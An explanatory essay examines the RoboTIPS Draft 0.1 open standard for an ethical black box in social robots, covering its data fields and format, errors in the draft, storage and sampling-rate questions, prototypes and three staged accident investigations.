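# The RoboTIPS draft open standard for an ethical black box in social robots

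## What the ethical black box is and why its authors wanted a standard

An ethical black box (EBB) is a data recorder for a social robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. After an accident, investigators can use it to find out what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published in May 2022, gives a draft specification for such a recorder. Alan Winfield and Anouk van Maris of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wrote the paper with Pericle Salvini and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford.

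The specification is an annex to a short paper and is labelled "Request For Comments, Draft 0.1". The authors offered it to the robot ethics community for discussion and planned further drafts. In a blog post of 16 May, *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft both early and incomplete. It covers only the data a recorder should save and the format of that data, but he thought this part central enough to open for comment on its own.

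### Definitions, and the word "ethical"

The draft defines an ethical black box as a system that securely records date- and time-stamped operational data from a social robot. It defines a social robot as "an intelligent service robot designed to interact with humans" and refers to the standard robotics vocabulary, BS ISO 8373:2021, for the meaning of "intelligent service robot". An earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle, Jirotka and others, 2020), counted care robots, smart toys and even autonomous vehicles as social robots. It anticipated separate recorder standards for vehicles, for healthcare robots, and for toys and educational robots. Draft 0.1 has a single format for all social robots.

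The authors called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. A footnote in the 2020 paper puts this more bluntly: "Because it would be unethical not to have one." The recorder makes no moral judgements, and the robot need not reason about ethics. Others connected the device more literally with machine ethics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a store for, above all, the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the part of the software that does its ethical reasoning. Draft 0.1 doesn't assume that the robot has an ethical governor.

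Whether leaving out a recorder is irresponsible depends on how likely accidents are and how badly an investigation would go without one. Winfield and colleagues addressed the likelihood in 2020 by contrasting social robots with industrial ones. Industrial robots work inside safety cages, in surroundings arranged for them, under trained operators, while social robots work close to children, elderly people and others with no training, in homes and streets that keep changing. Social robots can also cause a wider range of harms, including deception, over-reliance on the robot and loss of privacy.

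This is a forecast, and the authors had little data to test it against. Apart from surgical robots and cars, the one non-industrial case they cited was a shopping-mall security robot that bruised a child's leg, known to them only because the press had reported it. But the moral claim holds even if accidents are rare, as long as some happen and the people affected have no independent way to learn why without a record. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a grandmother who lies injured on the floor while her care robot wanders about, having failed to call for help. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer. The argument seems best suited to mechanical harms, because a fall or a collision happens at a moment that a log can capture, while over-reliance may build up over months.

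### From the flight recorder to RoboTIPS

In the late 1940s the Royal Air Force used "black box" informally for navigational instruments, and by the mid-1960s the phrase had come to mean the flight data recorder. Larger aircraft began to carry these recorders in 1958. Early models logged data on navigation, the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones log more than 1,000 parameters, including the autopilot settings, which are probably aviation's closest equivalent to a robot's decisions. Road vehicles have a similar device, the event data recorder. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for it in 2004 and revised the standard in 2021. Both devices keep only the most recent data, typically 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder.

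*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) applied the idea to robots. It proposed that robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, because investigators need the record to establish why a robot caused an accident and who is responsible, and because the public is unlikely to trust robots without that transparency. The demand has since varied in strength. In a blog post about the paper, *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) wanted the recorder in all robots "as standard". Two years later, in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) wanted the law to require it, for some AI systems as well as robots. The 2022 paper expresses only a hope that regulators will require it.

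The claim about trust rests on an analogy with air travel. Writing for bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Jirotka argued that people accept flying despite its disasters partly because impartial investigators reconstruct what happened. In her view, the recorder improves safety only as part of such an investigation, one that also draws on witnesses and experts.

The 2017 proposal did not settle the engineering details. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* listed research still needed on which data to record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy. RoboTIPS, short for "Developing Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy", then took on much of the practical work. According to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project as a fellowship for Jirotka,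 with Winfield as co-investigator, from March 2019 to February 2024. Oxford led it, with the Bristol Robotics Laboratory as its partner. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* lists the industry partners as Consequential Robotics, Designability, NNT Group, Open Bionics and Reach Robotics.

RoboTIPS was a project on responsible innovation, the practice of involving the public and other affected groups while a technology is still being developed. The recorder was meant to be a worked example of this practice. The team planned to build a hardware model and a software model, both open source, and test them in three staged accidents.

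### A passive recorder

The RoboTIPS draft standard describes every intelligent robot, at an abstract level, as three connected subsystems: sensors, a decision-making process, and actuators, which are the motors and other moving parts. The recorder stores sensor readings, the robot's decisions (ideally with the reasons for them), the movement that the controller demanded, and the position that the actuator reached. Comparing the last two lets an investigator tell a bad command from a motor that failed to carry out a good one. Every entry carries a date and time.

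The recorder may have to store a lot of data. The 2020 paper gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Pepper's recorder would need to log the robot's decisions, along with samples from four microphones and two cameras, joint positions, speech and screen output, battery level, wireless connection status and the robot's location in the room.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder accepts what the controller sends and must not affect the robot's operation. The 2022 paper states this rule without arguing for it, but one reason for it is that a recorder that could influence the robot would be another possible cause of an accident. Investigators would have to rule it out before they could rely on its contents.

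Developers may implement the recorder as a software module alongside the robot's control system, or as a separate process accessed over a network. They may also put the module in a physical box attached to the robot, but specifying that hardware is outside the scope of draft 0.1. The 2020 paper described a rugged unit designed to survive accidents, but a developer can satisfy draft 0.1 without one, which is a departure from aviation.

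Both software arrangements have drawbacks. A module that shares a processor with the controller can slow the robot down even if it never sends anything back. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *The "Why did you do that?" Button* that producing detailed log files can cause significant performance overheads. A networked recorder avoids most of that overhead but depends on the connection. In the 2020 paper's fictional accident, the robot's link to the smart home dropped out intermittently, including around the time of the fall. A recorder that relied on that link could be missing the data investigators most needed. Draft 0.1 does not require the robot to store records until a lost connection returns.

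### Four reasons for a standard

The 2022 paper gives four reasons for a standard recorder:

- Investigations of accidents and near misses would benefit from a common approach.
- Designers and operators would have data for debugging and improving their robots.
- The robot could draw on the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?"
- Developers could share implementations and adapt them to different robots, which might encourage manufacturers to sell general-purpose recorders and regulators to require them.

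Only the argument from sharing directly supports a standard. Debugging and explanation both need a log, but a private format known only to the manufacturer would work for both. Even the argument from investigation, as the paper presents it, concerns the difficulty of working with no data at all. The 2020 paper gives better support for a common format. It notes that investigators of recent fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles had to involve the manufacturer to get essential data from a proprietary logger. Investigators are in a weak position if they need the company whose product they are examining to decode the evidence. A published format would reduce that dependence, but only for investigators who can obtain the records, and draft 0.1 has no rules on access.

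### Can a robot explain itself from its own recorder?

The argument from explanation conflicts with the passive design. The authors concede in a footnote that answering "why" questions would require the robot's control system to read its own recorder, which would violate the principle of passivity, but they don't discuss the conflict further.

Helping robots explain themselves was an early aim of the ethical black box. In 2017, Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”* reported that the recorder's data could help robots explain their actions to users in ordinary language. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory described the recorder as what a social robot would use to explain its behaviour, and the RoboTIPS staff page lists Winfield as overseeing both the recorder and an "explainer system". The project wanted a recorder that does not intervene in events but that the robot can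 also consult while it works.

A separate program could read a copy of the log and answer the user on a phone or tablet without sending anything back to the controller, but then the robot itself would no longer do the explaining. Alternatively, the controller could keep a second log for its own use. This would leave the recorder untouched, but explanation would no longer be a reason for having it.

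Another difficulty is that the log would have to contain much more than a list of actions to support the method the draft cites for its "why" questions. That method, by Koeman and colleagues, applies to robots whose high-level decisions come from a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. As the program runs, it records key events: a belief changes, a condition for a plan is met, the program selects that plan, and an action follows. To explain the action, the software works backwards through these events. The robot acted because the action's preconditions held and because it had earlier selected a plan containing that action. The user can then ask why it selected the plan. A dictionary written for the application translates the logical terms into English.

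Draft 0.1 provides for a decision code and, optionally, a short reason in text, such as the paper's example, "obstacle detected". That reason answers one "why" question but gives no information for answering a follow-up. Manufacturers could put a fuller trace in the fields the draft leaves for their own use, but a general-purpose explainer could not rely on finding it there.

It is also unclear how much users want such answers. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions the participants would want to ask. Questions about the details of how the robot carried out a task were the most common, at 21.4%. Participants also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and "why" questions had the second-lowest average of the twelve categories.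 The highest ratings went to questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure it acts correctly, most of which can't be answered from a record of past events.

These results shouldn't count too heavily against the recorder, because most of the scenarios showed ordinary chores, with a few reports of failures such as a broken plate. A person whose relative has been hurt may care far more about "why" questions. Wachowiak and colleagues also give the best argument for keeping a log, which is that a language model with no access to a robot's actual history may make up its answers. But this argument supports a log that the robot's question-answering software can read, and the passivity rule forbids that if the software is part of the robot's control system.

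### Why an open standard, and why a request for comments

The RoboTIPS draft bases its choice of an open standard on criteria from Bruce Perens, who created The Open Source Definition, a widely used statement of what counts as open-source software. Under these criteria, anyone may read and implement an open standard without paying a royalty. The standard should create a fair market for competing implementations, so that users have a choice. The body that administers it may not favour one implementer over another except on technical compliance. Implementers may extend the standard or offer only a subset of it.

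Winfield called these good reasons without elaborating. The absence of a fee matters most for a device that few manufacturers are yet obliged to install, since a charge would give them another reason to leave it out. The freedom to extend the standard or use only part of it is harder to reconcile with investigators' needs. Two recorders could both follow the draft and still share little beyond a basic structure, because most operational data fields are optional and each manufacturer or operator assigns its own decision codes.

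The document takes its form from the early internet, whose specifications for file transfer and email were called requests for comments (RFCs) because they began as drafts for revision. Winfield adopted the name partly "as a mark of respect". He asked readers to comment publicly under his blog post or write to him, and promised to acknowledge any comment that led to a change. The Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots* describes a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group on data analytics, at which the project also presented the standard to robotics experts and invited suggestions.

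This was a sensible way to start, since nobody outside the project had yet tried to implement the document, and it took less work than convening a standards committee. But Perens's scheme assumes that an organisation administers the standard and treats implementers alike. Draft 0.1 names no such organisation, and its only procedure for settling disagreements is that the authors will revise the text in response to feedback.

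## What the recorder stores and in what format

Draft 0.1 divides the recorder's contents into three types of record. One Meta Data (MD) record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. One Data Data (DD) record gives the number of Robot Data (RD) records in storage and the period they cover. The remaining space is for the RD records, which are time-stamped entries of what the robot sensed, did or decided.

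Each recorder can hold up to n RD records, where n depends on its storage capacity. It writes them in order from 1 to n, then returns to record 1 and overwrites the oldest data. The draft has no rule for stopping this cycle after an accident, so investigators will eventually lose the data they need unless someone copies the log or switches the robot off in time.

Records of all three types have the same basic structure:

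- a two-letter label (MD, DD or RD)
- the size of the record, as a number of fields and a number of characters
- the date and time at which the recorder wrote it
- the data fields, each starting with a four-character label such as `batL` for battery level
- a checksum, which is a number computed from the contents so that a reader can detect accidental corruption.

The recorder stores everything in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so a person can read most of a log in a text editor. But ASCII has no accented letters or non-Latin scripts, so a robot that speaks Japanese could not log its conversations in Japanese script. The timestamps also have no time zone. A recorder that follows local time would log the same hour twice when the clocks go back, which could confuse anyone matching the log to a witness's account.

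### Identifying the robot and its records

The MD record must contain the robot's name, its manufacturer, contact details for the responsible person, and the name and version of the recorder. The robot's version or model number, its serial number and its operator are optional. The draft's example describes a NAO, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran, and lists the Bristol Robotics Laboratory as the operator and Winfield as the responsible person.

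The serial number should probably be compulsory. A care home may own several robots of the same model, and a log without a serial number doesn't show which one it came from. The record also has no separate field for the version of the robot's control software, although a recent update might explain why a robot suddenly behaved differently.

The DD record must contain the number of RD records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position in storage where the next one will go. In the draft's example, 400 records cover 1 March to 1 May 2022. These figures are only illustrative, since at the default rate of one record every two seconds, 400 records would cover about 13 minutes.

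### The fields for robot data

An RD record can contain any of the following fields, in addition to the size, date, time and checksum. A zero in the format column stands for a digit.

| Label | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| `botT` | time on the robot's own clock (required) | 10 characters |
| `actD`, `actV` | actuator number, with the position demanded (`actD`) or reached (`actV`) | 000:±0000.00 |
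| `batL` | battery level | 3 characters |
| `tchS`, `irSe`, `lfSe` | number and value of a touch, infrared or line-following sensor | 00:000 |
| `gyrV`, `accV` | number of a gyroscope or accelerometer, with three values | 00:±0000:±0000:±0000 |
| `tmpV` | temperature sensor number and value | 00:±0000 |
| `micI` | microphone number, clip length and sound clip | WAV file in hexadecimal |
| `camF` | camera number, image length and still image | JPEG file in hexadecimal |
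| `txtC`, `txtR` | user's command, robot's reply | text |
| `decC` | decision code and optional reason | 0000:text |
| `wifi` | connection status and signal strength | 0:00 |
| `sysX` | data that the manufacturer or operator defines | 00:text |

The table includes the robot's own time because the robot's clock may differ from the recorder's. This is the only required field in the table, so a recorder could comply with the draft by storing times and checksums but nothing about what the robot sensed, did or decided.

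The draft has to allow some freedom in what is logged, because a robot without a camera has no images to log. But it could have required the recorder to log a given type of sensor or actuator whenever the robot has one. Leaving out the decision code would be harder to defend on the grounds that robots differ, since the draft itself describes every intelligent robot as having a decision-making process.

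### Decoding an example

The draft's sample RD record comes from a simple robot with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors. At 16:40:20 on 20 April 2022, the left wheel is at -175.54 and the right wheel at 102.09. Infrared sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. The robot has a WiFi connection, and its WiFi value and battery level are both 255. The decision code is 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected".

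A comment beside the code explains that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but this comment is for readers of the draft and would not be in the log. An investigator would see only 0020 and "obstacle detected", and would need the manufacturer's list of codes to learn that the robot had decided to turn left.

The wheel values are angles. *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (Robohub, 2021) describes Winfield's prototype logging them in degrees, and the numbers in the draft fit that unit. Because angles give positions rather than speeds, an investigator would have to compare successive records to see how the wheels were moving. But the prototype ran on a simulated e-puck, a small research robot whose wheels can turn about once a second, so at the default rate a wheel could make nearly two full turns between records. If the angle resets to zero after each turn, which the draft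 doesn't rule out, the log would not show how far the wheel had travelled. The example also omits the demanded position, so an investigator couldn't use it to check whether the motors had followed the controller's commands.

The infrared readings are harder to interpret. The e-puck has eight infrared sensors too, and the programming interface in unifr-api-epuck's *WebotsEpuck* lists them clockwise from the front right, with readings that rise from 0 to 4,095 as an object gets nearer. On that numbering, sensors 6 and 7 face left, and the robot in the example was turning towards the obstacle. *Simple Foraging and Random Aggregation Strategy for swarm robotics without communication* gives a control program by Loma Marconi that puts sensor 6 on the right of a simulated e-puck, which agrees with the draft's comment. But in that program a reading of 0.05 means nothing is in range and smaller readings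 mean an object is nearer, so 0.23 could not occur.

The draft's values are presumably invented, and it doesn't name the robot. Still, two programs for the same model of robot number its sensors differently and use scales that run in opposite directions. The MD record has no field for a map of the sensors or for their units, so an investigator might put the obstacle on the wrong side of the robot.

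### Decision codes and manufacturer-defined fields

The draft leaves the meaning of each decision code to the manufacturer or operator because the available decisions vary with the robot and its job. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) gave possible codes for an e-puck: 1 for stop, 2 for turn left and 3 for turn right. It suggested that a second number could give the size of an action, so that 2 and 40 would mean "turn left 40 degrees". A reason could follow, such as "avoid obstacle right". Draft 0.1 kept the code and the optional reason but not the second number, so a manufacturer who wants to log the 40 degrees must put it in the reason or in a separate field.

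A universal list of codes would be hard to write, since a care robot and a warehouse robot have few decisions in common. Requiring every manufacturer to publish its own list or store it in the recorder would be much easier, but the draft requires neither. Codes are also harder to apply to some robots. If a neural network turns camera images directly into motor commands, there may be no discrete choice such as "turn left" to log, and someone would have to define what counts as a decision.

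For data that the named fields don't cover, the draft provides `sysX`, the "system exclusive" field. It consists of a two-digit number and text of any length, so a manufacturer can define up to 99 such fields. The DD and RD records may contain these fields but the MD record may not, even though a list of codes or a map of sensors would naturally belong there.

Robots that differ much from a small wheeled robot will depend heavily on `sysX`. For example, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder that logged twelve values from a powered exoskeleton. Draft 0.1 has named fields for the elbow positions, temperatures and decisions, but the other six values, four of muscle activity and two of torque, would have to go in `sysX`. Another program could extract those six values but not interpret them.

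### Timing and fast events

The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensor data every two seconds by default, and camera images every ten seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. The recorder logs user commands and the robot's replies whenever they occur. None of these groups includes the robot's decisions. If a recorder samples decisions every two seconds, it will miss any that the robot makes and reverses between samples, so it would be safer to log each one as it happens.

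At the draft's default rate of one sensor record every two seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres between records. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on the safety specification for robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes contact that traps a person, which lasts longer than half a second, from briefer contact in which the person can recoil. A bump that lasts half a second has a one in four chance of coinciding with a sensor record. Later records might show that the robot had stopped or changed direction, but not whether it braked before or after it hit someone.

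Recorders in aircraft and cars sample faster. The US flight recorder specification in eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 135* normally requires four readings of vertical acceleration per second. Car recorders in the United States have had to save five seconds of data before a crash at two samples per second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the country's road safety agency, will raise this to 20 seconds at ten samples per second, phased in over four years from September 2028. NHTSA (2024) expected the higher rate to help investigators better understand the sequence of events before a crash.

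A car recorder can record at a high rate without needing much storage because it holds recent data in temporary memory and saves them permanently only when a crash triggers it. Draft 0.1 has no equivalent trigger. A robot recorder could, for instance, keep a detailed log of the seconds around any sudden jolt or emergency stop, alongside the slower continuous log.

### How much storage a recorder needs

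The draft gives no storage estimates, but its field lengths allow a rough calculation. A sensor record like the one in the example, with the missing robot time added, is about 230 bytes. One record every two seconds makes 43,200 records a day, or about 10 MB.

Images need far more space than sensor data. The camera frame in the draft's timing example is 307,200 bytes. Storing it as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for each byte, doubles it to 614,400 bytes. At one frame every ten seconds, the recorder stores 8,640 frames a day, or about 5.3 GB. A 64 GB memory card would then hold about 12 days of sensor data and images, compared with more than 17 years of sensor data alone.

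The true figure for images is probably lower. According to GCtronic's wiki, the e-puck's camera has a maximum resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, or 307,200 pixels in total. The draft's figure therefore looks like a pixel count, and a compressed JPEG would normally take up fewer bytes. If a frame took up 50,000 bytes, the same card would last about ten weeks. A more compact text encoding would also save space. Base 64, described in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), increases the size of binary data by a third instead of doubling it.

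The draft sets no default for sound, which could need as much space as images. One microphone recording continuously at 16,000 two-byte samples per second would produce about 5.5 GB of hexadecimal text a day.

Given these figures, saving storage is also a weak reason for the two-second default. Ten sensor records per second would take up about 200 MB a day, less than 4% of the space used by images in the draft's example. Processor load or network traffic might justify a slower rate on some robots, but the draft doesn't discuss either.

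### Overwriting records of different lengths

The overwriting rule is simple if all records have the same length, but an image record is more than 2,600 times as long as a sensor record. Writing an image over an old sensor record would also destroy the thousands of records that followed, and writing a sensor record over an old image would leave part of the image behind.

One solution is to give every record a slot large enough for an image. This would make n a fixed number, as the draft requires, but each 230-byte sensor record would take up more than 600,000 bytes. The 64 GB card would hold about two days of data instead of 12.

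Another option is to delete enough old records to fit each new one. The Linux kernel's *printk ringbuffer*, which stores the operating system's log messages, works this way. It keeps one pointer to the oldest block of data and another to the next free position, and moves the oldest-block pointer forward to make room before it writes. The draft's DD record has a pointer to the next free position but identifies the oldest record only by date and time, so a reader would have to search for it. The number of records the recorder could hold would also vary with the mix of images and sensor data. A developer could instead save each record as a separate file, but the DD record's pointer counts bytes from the start of the storage medium, so it would then have no clear meaning.

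### Could two recorders read each other's files?

The draft contains several contradictions, some of which would prevent a program written for one recorder from reading another's log.

| Item | Contradiction or error | Effect on another program |
|---|---|---|
| Record size | 12 characters in the notes, 13 in the common structure and the DD example | Misreads everything after it |
| Character count | 130 for a standard DD record, but the labels and fields add up to 154 | May look for the next record in the wrong place |
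| Checksum | 64 bits, which takes 16 hexadecimal characters, but the field lists allow 8 and the common structure 4 | Cannot verify the record and may misjudge where it ends |
| Robot time | 10 characters, but supposedly in the same format as the recorder's time, which takes 12 | Misreads the fields that follow |
| Sensor and WiFi values | The example has 001:0.05 where the format is 00:000, and 1:255 where it is 0:00 | Misreads or rejects the values |
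| Required robot time | Missing from the sample RD record | A strict program rejects the record |
| `ebbN` | The recorder's name in the MD record, the number of records in the DD record | None, if the program checks the record type |
| Time order | A "Run" command has the same time as a "Halt" command eight records earlier | The log is readable but misleading |
| DD date | The sample is dated 20 April but lists a newest record from 1 May | The log is readable but misleading |

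The errors in length are the most serious because most fields have a fixed width and the draft defines no character to separate them. If a program reads 12 characters for the record size but the recorder has written 13, the program will treat the last digit as the start of the next label. It will find "0ebb" instead of "ebbD" and either stop or misread the rest of the record.

The draft standard also does not yet specify the function for computing the checksum. Two developers could agree on its length and still get different results from the same data, so each would treat the other's intact records as corrupt. A 32-bit checksum would fit the eight characters in the field lists and would be enough to catch accidental errors, though not necessarily deliberate tampering.

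A program could still read the file despite the error in time order, but the error could mislead an investigation. If an investigator sorted the records by time, the robot would appear to have received orders to halt and to run at the same instant. The error looks like a copying mistake in the draft, but a real log could contain a similar fault. The draft has no rule for records that arrive late or out of order.

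Most of these errors would be easy to correct in a second draft. A complete sample file with a valid checksum would help even more, because developers could test their programs against it. The promised open-source library could serve the same purpose if its code matched the text of the standard.

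## Prototypes and staged accident investigations

The RoboTIPS team began building recorders before it published the draft. In his May 2022 post, Winfield names two, one for the e-puck and one for MiRo, an animal-like robot. In its staged accidents, the team also used recorders with a Pepper robot and a powered exoskeleton.

### The e-puck prototype

In February 2021 Winfield started writing a recorder in Python. He wrote on Robohub that a recorder for one particular robot would have been straightforward, but he set out to write a general module that would work on any robot with some customisation. A developer would only have to supply a description of the robot and a function that fetches its data.

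The description is a Python dictionary, a structure that stores values under names. In the e-puck's dictionary, the first entry gives the robot's type, version and serial number. The other entries are lists of zeros, with two zeros for the motors, eight for the infrared sensors, and one each for the battery level and the decision code. The length of each list shows how many motors or sensors the robot has. When the recorder fetches data, it replaces the zeros with live readings, so the same dictionary describes the robot and holds its data.

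Draft 0.1 kept a standard menu of fields but lost two useful features of the dictionary. Winfield wanted every dictionary to include the robot's version and serial number, which the draft makes optional. The dictionary also listed the data the robot should produce. If a robot with eight infrared sensors logged only seven readings, an investigator could see from the dictionary that one was missing. The draft has no such list, so an investigator could not tell from the log whether a reading was missing or the robot had only seven sensors.

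Winfield tested the prototype in March 2021. His e-pucks were in the laboratory and he was at home under lockdown, so he used a simulated one in a program called V-REP. The robot followed a black line past a potted plant and a barrier of three cylinders. Once a second, as he explained on Robohub, the recorder ran the fetching function, which:

1. opened a network connection to the simulator
2. sent a dummy packet to prompt a reply
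3. waited for 64 bytes of data, containing 16 numbers
4. converted the wheel angles to degrees, rounded the readings and put them in the dictionary
5. closed the connection.

The 16 numbers were the robot's time, two motor commands, two wheel angles, three line-sensor readings and eight infrared readings. None of them was a decision code, so an investigator would have had to infer from the motor commands when the robot switched between its two behaviours, following a line and following a wall. The test therefore covered sensors and actuators but not decisions, which are arguably the hardest to log.

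The dummy packet also partly conflicts with the rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. It contains three arbitrary numbers and can't command a movement, so operational data still flow one way. But the robot has to receive and answer requests, and a faulty recorder that sent thousands of them a second could slow it down. A robot that sent its data on its own schedule would avoid this risk.

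Winfield expected that a recorder inside the robot would probably not request data. It might instead receive messages from the controller or read the data from shared memory. He thought an external recorder would most likely use the request method he had tested. Draft 0.1 allows external recorders but has no rule on whether they may send requests.

### The MiRo and Pepper recorders

Winfield's post mentions that the team tested the MiRo recorder but gives no details of it. According to RoboTIPS, Van Maris worked on the technical development of Pepper's recorder and helped design and run the mock accidents in Bristol. The project's reports on the Pepper trials refer to the robot's data logs but do not list the fields or the sampling rate.

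Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) set out the plan for the trial in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* while the specification was still under development. Their plan is the best guide to what Pepper's recorder was meant to store. They expected the data to include smart-home readings of the user's position and condition, the robot's video, voice recordings, and internal states such as the robot's operating mode and its estimate of the user's condition.

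Draft 0.1 has named fields for images and sound but none for smart-home data or for the robot's estimate of the user's condition. If a robot fails to call for help after a fall, that estimate could be the most important item in the log, because it would show whether the robot had detected the fall. A manufacturer could log the estimate in a `sysX` field, but nothing in the draft would prompt it to.

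### How the team staged an accident

In 2019 Winfield planned three staged accidents, involving a care robot, a toy robot and a driverless car. The team later dropped the car. After the toy case, the team intended to use bionic prostheses, but the third accident eventually involved an exoskeleton.

The exoskeleton paper by Winfield and colleagues describes the method, in which volunteers play the victim and the witnesses. Only the victim knows the whole scenario in advance, so the witnesses first see the accident or its aftermath as it unfolds. The volunteers improvise within their roles instead of learning lines. If the scenario involves physical harm, the stage manager pauses the action at the moment of the accident and helps the victim into position.

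The investigators arrive later the same day, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspect the scene, interview the witnesses and read the recorder's log. They then try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The paper argues that the investigation is real even though the accident is simulated, because the investigators use the same process and kinds of evidence as in a real case. It acknowledges that a real investigation would take weeks or months and involve more than two people.

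Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led all three investigations. *New paper* (Winfield, 2024) describes him as an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare.

### A care robot and an injured resident

The first case was based on the story of the injured grandmother from the project's earlier papers. The team ran a pilot in April 2022 in the Bristol Robotics Laboratory's assisted living studio. Five colleagues from the laboratory played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing scheme. All were men, so the resident, Rose, became Ross. The neighbour found Ross injured on the kitchen floor beside an overturned chair while Pepper moved around the room with no obvious purpose.

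Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman of the University of Oxford investigated the pilot. They combined the recorder's data with witness testimony, which Winfield called "not always reliable", and correctly worked out the robot's role. They also recommended changes to how the home was run. Winfield withheld the details because the team planned to run the scenario again with new volunteers, who might read his blog.

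The team staged the full event in July 2022, with five volunteers and a Pepper robot programmed to behave in a set way. RoboTIPS reported that two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety, also deduced the robot's role correctly. The project said it was drafting a full report for an open-access journal. But neither the blog post nor the announcement describes what the robot had done or which log entries revealed its role, so they give little basis for judging how much the recorder contributed.

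### A toy dog and psychological harm

The second case, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned a young girl whose attachment to her robot dog had become an addiction and a source of stress. There were several causes, including a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the accident or the girl's distress. RoboTIPS reported that the investigators used testimony and the recorder's data to find out why the robot had misbehaved.

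This result is narrower than an explanation of the girl's distress. The team presumably had to prepare the log for the occasion, since there was no staged accident to record. The case also depended on the log being accurate despite the virus, which could have falsified the record if it had taken over the controller.

In February 2025, the team presented a poster on its mock investigations, *On the Investigation of Psychological Accidents Involving Social Robots Using Data Recorders*, at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris. For a harm that builds up gradually, like the girl's addiction, investigators need a history of how the child and the robot behaved over weeks or months.

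A recorder could supply part of that history. Touch readings, commands and replies would show when and how often the girl played with the dog, and whether she played for longer over the months. If the dog's replies changed on a particular date, investigators could ask her parents whether she had seemed different from then on. But the log couldn't establish that she was distressed or that the dog was the reason, so investigators would also need to hear from the girl, her family and probably a psychologist.

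Storage also matters more here than in a case of physical injury, because a recorder that keeps images could overwrite the start of a slow change before anyone checked. A log without images or sound would go back much further but contain less about how the girl reacted.

Witness accounts can also be hard to interpret. Investigators interviewed for the project noted that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for instance as shy. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, reports this and contrasts it with aviation, where it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the control system "a bit aggressive". If a child reports that her robot dog was angry, an investigator must first find out which sounds or movements she means and then look for them in the log. Even if her interpretation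 is wrong about the robot, it is still evidence because it may explain how she responded.

### The exoskeleton accident

The third case took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 21 February 2024 and is the only one with a full published account. It used an upper-body exoskeleton made by the Bristol company Tribonix. The device weighs 6.2 kg and straps to the wearer's upper arms and forearms. Its motors bend and straighten the elbows to help the wearer carry up to 6 kg.

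The recorder logged 12 values once a second. Four were readings of muscle electrical activity from electromyography (EMG) sensors on the biceps and triceps of each arm. Two were the decision signals that activate the left and right elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A microcontroller in the exoskeleton sent the data by Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved them in a comma-separated values (CSV) file. On the day, a minor fault kept the EMG data out of the log.

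In the scenario, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift heavy boxes onto warehouse shelves while Mike supervises him. They argue, a scuffle follows, and Mike falls and hurts his back. He accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's added strength to push him deliberately, but Paul denies it. Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge Paul to take a break, but he carries on alone without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic can't move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

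The team had cut the power. Paul later says that the device stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face, while the senior manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

Macrae and his co-investigator, Jack Hughes, interviewed Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. They soon realised that there had been two accidents, and they were much more confident about one than the other.

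The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, so the investigators inferred that Paul might not have pushed Mike. They had low confidence in this inference because the EMG data were missing. In an earlier manuscript, Winfield and colleagues called the confidence "reasonable", but the published wording fits the evidence better because the recorder measured only the elbows, and a person can shove someone with a shoulder or with rigid arms. A quick push could also fall between two readings, which were a second apart. EMG data might have shown whether Paul tensed his arms, but not whether he meant to push.

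**Paul's fall.** Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the fall. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power while Paul was lifting a box. They were right about the loss of power. Paul was lifting a box in the staged story, but for safety the team had disconnected the power when the volunteer was not moving one, so the recorded events did not match that part of the finding. The elbow and torque readings from the preceding seconds might have revealed the mismatch. In a real accident, it could matter a great deal whether the arms were under load when they froze.

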